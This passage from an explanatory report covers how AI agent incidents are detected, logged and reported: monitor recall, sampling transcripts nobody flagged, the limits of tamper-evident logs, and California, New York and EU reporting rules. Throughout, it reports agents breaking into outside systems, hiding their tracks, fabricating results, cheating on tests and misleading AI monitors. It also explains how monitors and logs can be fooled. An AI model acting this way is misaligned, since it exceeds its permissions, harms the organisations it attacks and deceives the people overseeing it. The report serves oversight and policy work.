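OpenAI and Anthropic both test their monitors this way. GovAI points out that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag the planted transcripts but not how often those transcripts reach a human reviewer, and later filters can discard them. Suppose the monitors read 90% of what the agents do. Of the 50 planted incidents, they flag 40, the later filters pass on 30, and the reviewers recognise 24 as serious. The whole process then catches:

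0.9 × 24 ÷ 50 ≈ 43%

A published recall of 80% would be correct, but people would have acted on only slightly more than 40% of such incidents. GovAI wants companies to publish the figure for each of these stages and the time between an attack and its detection.

Recall also applies only to incidents like the planted ones. In the earlier example, the monitors found 60% of the incidents that staff reported. If the same monitors found 80% of planted incidents, chance could explain the gap, because there were only 20 staff reports. If the gap lasted for months, the planted incidents would probably be too easy to find.

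Real incidents make more convincing tests. Anthropic checked whether its current safeguards would have caught intrusions by its own models. The cyber classifiers on one of its newer models would have blocked all three intrusions it studied in depth, and the classifiers that block dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two. New offline monitors that read the models' written reasoning would have missed only the intrusion by Claude Mythos 5, which worries Anthropic most.

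With so few cases, a percentage would mean little, and it is more useful to know which intrusion the monitors missed and why. Anthropic may also have designed some of the newer safeguards with these intrusions in mind. The known incidents are also the ones somebody found, so they may be easier to detect than those still undiscovered in the logs.

### Reading transcripts that nobody flagged

Monitors and searches find the kinds of incident somebody thought to look for. To find other kinds, the developer can have people closely read a random sample of unflagged transcripts.

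Often the sample will contain no incidents. If 1 in 1,000 unflagged transcripts contained an incident, a random sample of 3,000 would contain none about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So if reviewers read 3,000 and find no incidents, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. This is the *rule of three*, which sets the upper limit at 3 ÷ n, where n is the sample size. The same rule gave the upper limit on the collision risk at Reagan National Airport.

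The first stage of Anthropic's scan left about 470 million transcripts unflagged. Finding no incidents in a sample of 3,000 would be compatible with a rate as high as 1 in 1,000, or as many as 470,000 incidents among the unflagged transcripts. There could well be none, but the sample couldn't establish that. To lower that limit to 100 incidents, reviewers would have to read about 14 million transcripts and find no incidents.

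Reviewers can also miss incidents in the transcripts they read. If they miss half, the limit doubles to 1 in 500. They are more likely to miss incidents in long transcripts, and the runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours each.

Reading a random sample of transcripts is much more informative when the group it comes from is small. Finding no incidents in a random sample of 3,000 from the 141,000 transcripts in Anthropic's first scan would suggest that the full set contained at most about 140. A developer should therefore sample most heavily where its agents could do the most damage, for example where they had internet access or other people's passwords, and more lightly everywhere else, in case it has misjudged where the danger is.

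Anthropic has published one small random check, but it covered only flagged transcripts. Its staff read 30 of 378 flagged transcripts from red-teaming on its contractors' platforms and found no clearly concerning misuse. By the rule of three, up to about 10% of the 378 could still contain such misuse.

### Mistakes by AI reviewers

No developer has enough people to read all its transcripts, so AI models do most of the reviewing, and the text they review can mislead them. Anthropic's offline monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 intrusion because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. According to The Decoder, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and in some of them the agents fabricated results or tried to cover their tracks. A reviewer that relies on such an agent's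 account will probably miss the incident.

As a precaution, a developer could show a second reviewer only the agent's actions and their results, not its explanations. This shouldn't replace the first review, because an agent's reasoning often reveals what it intends before it acts, as Kirgis and colleagues note. Cases where the two reviewers disagree would be good ones for a person to read.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI models and people can tell whether a record is faithful. The researchers had five coding agents carry out 14 software tasks, then altered a copy of each of 115 records in one place by removing, changing or adding a passage. The AI and human readers saw one record at a time and had to say whether it had been altered.

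| Reader | Altered records it called altered | Unaltered records it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini had by far the highest recall, partly because it flagged two in five of the unaltered records. The alterations were subtle because the researchers had reworked them until an AI model shown both versions side by side couldn't reliably identify the altered one.

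The AI readers also overstated the support for their evidence. For each answer, they quoted passages from the record and stated whether anything besides the agent's own words supported each passage. The share of quotations they said had such support was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the share that did. Between 4% and 15% of the quotations weren't in the material.

Sonnet 5's answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. The researchers gave it another 14 records that contained an invented sentence. When they asked whether each record was faithful, it objected to all 14, but also to 5 of 13 honest records. When they asked only what had happened, it repeated the invented sentence as the agent's own report every time. A monitor that only summarises transcripts may therefore pass on false statements that it would have caught if asked to check them.

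### What a tamper-evident log can't show

A reviewer also can't find an incident that is missing from the log. Companies sometimes offer *tamper-evident* logs as proof of what their agents did. These logs can show that nobody has changed the entries since the system wrote them, which is called *integrity*, but not that the system recorded everything the agents did.

The usual technique is a *hash chain*. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of text, and it changes if the text changes. Each entry in the log includes the hash of the entry before it, so if someone edits an old entry, it no longer matches the hash stored in the next one.

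A hash chain can't guarantee a log's integrity if one party controls the whole log. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening AI-designed genetic sequences, explains that such a party can rewrite the log from any point and recalculate the hashes. The party can also delete the most recent entries, because the first 900 entries of a valid chain of 1,000 are themselves a valid chain. To detect either change, someone else has to hold the latest hash and the number of entries.

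None of these precautions helps with an event that never entered the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) therefore rates integrity separately, on a scale from no protection to digital signatures. It measures completeness as the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and also measures how many of the necessary details the record includes for each action. If a log shows that an agent queried a database but not what it asked for, nobody can tell whether the query was an incident.

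Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the log kept by a coding agent's *harness*, the software that runs the agent and passes messages between the AI model and its tools. They then made the harness write false logs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never written. All 28 logs passed the hash chain's check, because nobody had changed them after the harness wrote them. A second log, kept outside the harness, showed that all 28 were false.

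Logs can be incomplete even when no one intends to deceive. When the model behind SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, sent several tool requests at once, the harness rejected them and recorded neither the requests nor the rejection. This or a similar fault affected 19 of 28 runs with one model. The logs looked orderly, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they had the second log.

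### Keeping a second record

The second log works because a harness can't do anything useful without contacting the AI model and acting on a computer. Dai and colleagues recorded, from outside the harness, every message to and from the model, every program that started and every file that changed. A simple program then compared the two logs. The harness had omitted anything that appeared only in the outside log, and had invented or changed anything that appeared only in its own.

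In the strictest test, the researchers fixed all the rules for the comparison before the runs. The program found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In an earlier test, it found 109 of 115 alterations but wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records under the exceptions named in advance. The false alarms fell to one only after the researchers added exceptions based on those same records. No task lasted more than seven minutes, so we don't know how well the method would work on runs that last a day.

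A harness can also give the model false information, such as a report that a failed software test passed. The false result then appears in the outside log of messages too, much as TEPCO's injected air distorted the instrument readings and misled the inspectors. Dai and colleagues staged this deception. Their record of the programs that ran included each test's original result, so it exposed the deception in all 11 runs where a test had failed. Whoever runs the outside log could also falsify it. The model's supplier may have its own copy of the messages to check the log against, and in this experiment that copy matched the log for all 708 calls to the model.

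Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, shows why a second record matters more for some conclusions than for others. Suppose a firm claims that a person approved every email its agent sent to outsiders. One unapproved email disproves this, even if half the other records are missing. To confirm it, an auditor needs evidence that the log contains every email. In Zhao's invented example, the agent's signed log lists three emails, while the firm's mail server shows four from the same account. The log's valid signature doesn't establish where the fourth email came from. The agent may have sent it without logging it, or a person may have used the account.

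Few agents come with such a second record. Dai and colleagues examined 16 software frameworks for running agents and found that none kept a log an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Developers can add one. An ordinary network log would be enough for some purposes, such as discovering intrusions like Anthropic's.

### Privacy and storage

A complete record of an agent's work can include customers' files, employees' messages and passwords that the agent came across. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) warn in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that such a record may expose sensitive data, and they cite research in which record-keeping raised concerns about surveillance at work. Employees who expect their managers to read the transcripts may switch to an unmonitored tool, which would make the record less complete.

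*Agent Flight Recorder* reduces the risk by encrypting the contents of each entry by default and letting the owner reveal entries one at a time, so an investigator can read the relevant hour without seeing the rest of the month. Zhao recommends that the second record contain only the details needed to check a particular claim, with limits on who can read it and how long the company keeps it. In the email example, the recipient, the time and a hash of the attachment would be enough.

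A full second record also takes up space. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, the outside log needed to be only 1.08 times the size of the records it checked, but the stored version was 2.78 times the size because some harnesses rewrote their whole log at every step and the researchers kept each version. At those ratios, a developer with a petabyte of transcripts would need about one to three more petabytes. Recording adds little delay. Nian and colleagues measured a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action for a system that checks each action before it happens and keeps a tamper-evident record.

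Deleting old transcripts protects privacy and saves space, but destroys evidence of undiscovered incidents. Anthropic discovered its January intrusion in August, so a six-month limit on keeping transcripts would have erased the evidence. A developer could delete most of the full transcripts after a few months and keep a short record of which outside systems each agent contacted and when. That record would be enough to discover an old intrusion and warn the victim, though probably not to explain why the agent did it.

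## Which AI incidents reach regulators and the public?

California, New York and the European Union require AI developers to report only the most serious incidents, and none of them requires the reports to be made public. According to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, the organisations that the companies' agents broke into, and government evaluators.

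### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to report any *critical safety incident*. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote the law's definition, which covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without permission, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
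2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

The threshold for a catastrophe is high. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with SB 53 and the EU rules, refers to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. Only the deception clause covers near misses, because it doesn't require anyone to have been harmed.

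The reporting duty applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers must report an incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each failure to report, according to The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Each penalty is therefore less than 0.2% of the developer's annual revenue.

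New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adopts California's definition. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025, she announced a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

The EU AI Act defines a *serious incident* as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition covers more kinds of harm than California's but leaves out near misses.

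The Act has separate reporting rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that make important decisions about people, and for the most powerful general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice adds detail to the rules for general-purpose models. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* gives two of the code's deadlines.

| Rules | Who reports | Deadline | Near misses |
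|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of the largest models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Only some deception by models |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Developers of the largest models | 72 hours | Only some deception by models |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and the organisations that use the systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | No |
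| EU code of practice, general-purpose models | Providers | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 for serious harm | Not without a security breach or serious harm |

The deadlines start only when the developer learns of the incident, so Anthropic could have met a 15-day deadline for the intrusion it took seven months to find. A developer that never searches its logs may not learn of the incidents it would have to report.

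SB 53's definition also covers models that the public can't use, so an incident during training or internal use can count if it is severe enough. Every three months, the largest developers must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, but these summaries needn't list incidents that have happened. GovAI wants both the US state laws and the EU rules to cover training, testing and internal use more fully.

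It also calls on legislators to specify what data developers must preserve, which suggests that current rules leave too much of that decision to the companies. After the attack on Hugging Face, 15 states demanded that evidence be kept, according to The Next Web, but such a demand can't recover logs that a company has already deleted.

A reporting duty on developers also misses some harm that only users see. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Under the EU rules for general-purpose models, a company that builds a product on someone else's model has no duty to report.

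These laws are spreading slowly. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found no other jurisdiction with mandatory AI incident reporting as of May 2026. By November, SB 53 had inspired a similar framework in Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026). They nevertheless thought California needed to ensure it received enough information about serious incidents.

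### The attack on Hugging Face

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California officials said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is unsurprising given the law's definition. The clauses on stolen weights and loss of control apply only if someone is hurt, and nobody was. The damage was also presumably nowhere near catastrophic.

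The deception clause comes closest to applying. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), the attackers tried to hide what they had done. But to apply the clause, officials would have had to decide that the agents had deceived OpenAI itself, and that this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Hundreds of agents attacking a company for two and a half days is at least some evidence of a higher risk, so another official might have decided differently.

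OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, according to GovAI. The code of practice has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches that doesn't require an injury, which probably explains the difference. But the EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it. OpenAI also wants a stronger law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it asked the state in August to require monitoring of models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That requirement would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the agents'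 posts on the German wiki. The Next Web points out that the wiki posts don't fit the European categories either, because they caused no clear security breach or measurable harm.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief, written by Zaheed Kara, recommends that policymakers:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
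3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Pilot *safe harbours*, which give companies some legal protection when they report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and make sure the whole industry learns the lessons.

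Extending SB 53 to near misses might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. If a near miss means an event that could have killed someone, a break-in at a software company may not qualify. Adding a separate category for unauthorised access to outside systems, whatever the damage, would cover such attacks more reliably.

The recommendation to follow up on fixes addresses a different problem, the one at Reagan National Airport, where the FAA had the controllers' warnings but didn't act on them.

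### Objections to wider reporting duties

One objection to a reporting law is that regulators would receive too many trivial reports to handle. If the law covered every near miss, it might include the tens of thousands of cases that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are reportedly investigating. Spending an hour on each of 20,000 reports would occupy about 11 full-time staff for a year. NASA expects its aviation reporting system to receive about 126,000 reports a year, so the number alone isn't prohibitive. But some of the AI agents' runs lasted more than a day, and if an expert needed ten hours to understand each case, the regulator would need about 110 people.

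A narrower reporting duty would avoid most of these problems. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine cases from safety-critical industries, considers both thresholds for mandatory reporting and channels for voluntary reporting. A regulator could use both by requiring a report whenever an agent enters an outside system without permission and inviting reports of everything else. By 1 October, OpenAI had told just over 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and even a small office could examine that many cases individually.

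Companies also worry that a report will become evidence against them, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI makes that fear realistic. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal from the policy institute IAPS, suggests a safe harbour for companies that take part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it also suggests a deposit that developers get back in instalments as long as they participate in good faith.

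A safe harbour could protect companies that have been careless with other people's systems. Denmark's aviation law excludes accidents and gross negligence from protection for this reason. A similar AI rule could protect a developer that reports an escaped agent before it does damage, but not one whose agents have already broken into another company. GovAI suggests a pilot, which seems right because nobody has tested how AI developers would respond.

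The third worry is that a report can teach attackers how to exploit a weakness. This is a good reason to delay publication until the weakness is fixed, but not to withhold a confidential report from the regulator or the victim. Services Australia couldn't fix its Medicare portal until OpenAI told it about the weakness. A regulator would have to protect its files well, since a collection of unfixed weaknesses would attract attackers.

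Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, have already agreed to share information confidentially with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how they were carrying out the agreement. Because the agreement covers sharing between companies, it doesn't guarantee that regulators or victims will be told anything.

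Legislators may also be acting before they know enough to write good rules. Singer and colleagues take this concern seriously but see SB 53 as a way to collect the missing evidence. But if the threshold is so high that hardly any incidents qualify, the reports will provide little of it.

### OpenAI's voluntary framework

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out a procedure for disclosing incidents that the law doesn't require it to report. Any employee can flag a possible case. Safety and alignment staff then examine what happened, what they still don't know and whether it affected anyone outside the company.

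Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three reporting tracks. The two simpler tracks have targets of six and twelve business days, but the track for complex cases has no deadline. OpenAI says the attack on Hugging Face would have gone on the complex track, so the framework wouldn't have set a date for disclosing OpenAI's most serious known incident.

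The framework is still an improvement. OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and it had often waited to combine several cases in one report, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. It can now publish a case before it has solved the underlying problem. But its own staff decide what to publish, and outsiders can't see which cases they turned down. OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents only after others made them public, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*.

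OpenAI warns readers not to infer from its reports how often its models misbehave. The number of reports is also misleading because one report can cover many incidents. One of the first six covers 27 instances of a model editing the summaries it used to continue its work. OpenAI could make the record much more useful by regularly publishing how many cases employees flagged, how many it confirmed and how many it disclosed.

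No industry-wide standard for reporting AI incidents exists yet. OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators, and is working on a way to report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

### Databases built from news reports

The broadest public sources are databases that collect press reports, such as the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They contain thousands of entries, but their coverage depends on what the press chooses to report. Mengesha and colleagues note that they over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow or widely spread harm. For example, a chatbot that gives slightly bad medical advice to a million people may never appear in them.

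Definitions of an incident also differ. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harm and near misses, while the OECD defines an incident as actual harm and calls potential dangers "hazards".

Mengesha and colleagues identify three influences on the number of entries, which we can write as:

entries = exposure × harm per exposure × share that gets reported

*Exposure* means the opportunity for harm, such as the number of chatbot conversations. Their method estimates exposure and total harm in two periods, then uses the trends to classify the problem. When exposure is rising, they call the problem "escalating" if harm per exposure is also rising and "mitigating" if it is falling.

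Adjusting for use helps only if the share of incidents reported stays about the same. Suppose that use of a system doubles, harm per use falls by 20%, and the press covers 3% of cases instead of 2%. The number of entries then rises to 2 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 2.4 times its old level. An analyst who adjusts for the doubled use but not for the extra press attention would conclude that harm per use had risen by 20%, and would call the problem "escalating" when it was improving. Press attention to rogue agents has almost certainly changed since the summer of 2026.

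The method's test case shows how much also depends on what one entry represents. The researchers asked how many conversations each year involved an AI system encouraging, or failing to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users. They used an AI model to search the AI Incident Database:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| Entries about individual people | 2 | 6 |
| Estimated number of harmful conversations | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |

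The problem grew threefold, sixfold or more than 5,000-fold, depending on the row. Three of the 2025 entries described safety tests. Another three were broader accounts, which presumably contributed nearly all of the very large total, and one of these was based on OpenAI's statement about its users. If OpenAI hadn't published its figures, the database might have shown far less harm, even though the same conversations would have taken place.

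### METR's catalogue

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is much smaller but more detailed. The 44 incidents in its June 2026 version break down as follows:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards (reports that accompany new models) | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

The catalogue is a selection of incidents. METR judged more than 100 solutions in its own tests to be cheating, and included only the most interesting after a quick review. The catalogue has 21 entries for Anthropic and three for OpenAI, but this doesn't show that Anthropic's models behave worse, since Anthropic may have published more. METR used Claude Opus 4.7 to grade the severity of each incident, including seven from that model's own system card.

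Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both deception and going beyond the task. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case. That is true of these 44, but the catalogue would be much less likely to include an incident in which the agent erased the evidence.

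METR warned that it couldn't rule out much more severe incidents that companies hadn't reported or hadn't noticed. At the time, Anthropic had not yet discovered Claude's January intrusion in its own files.
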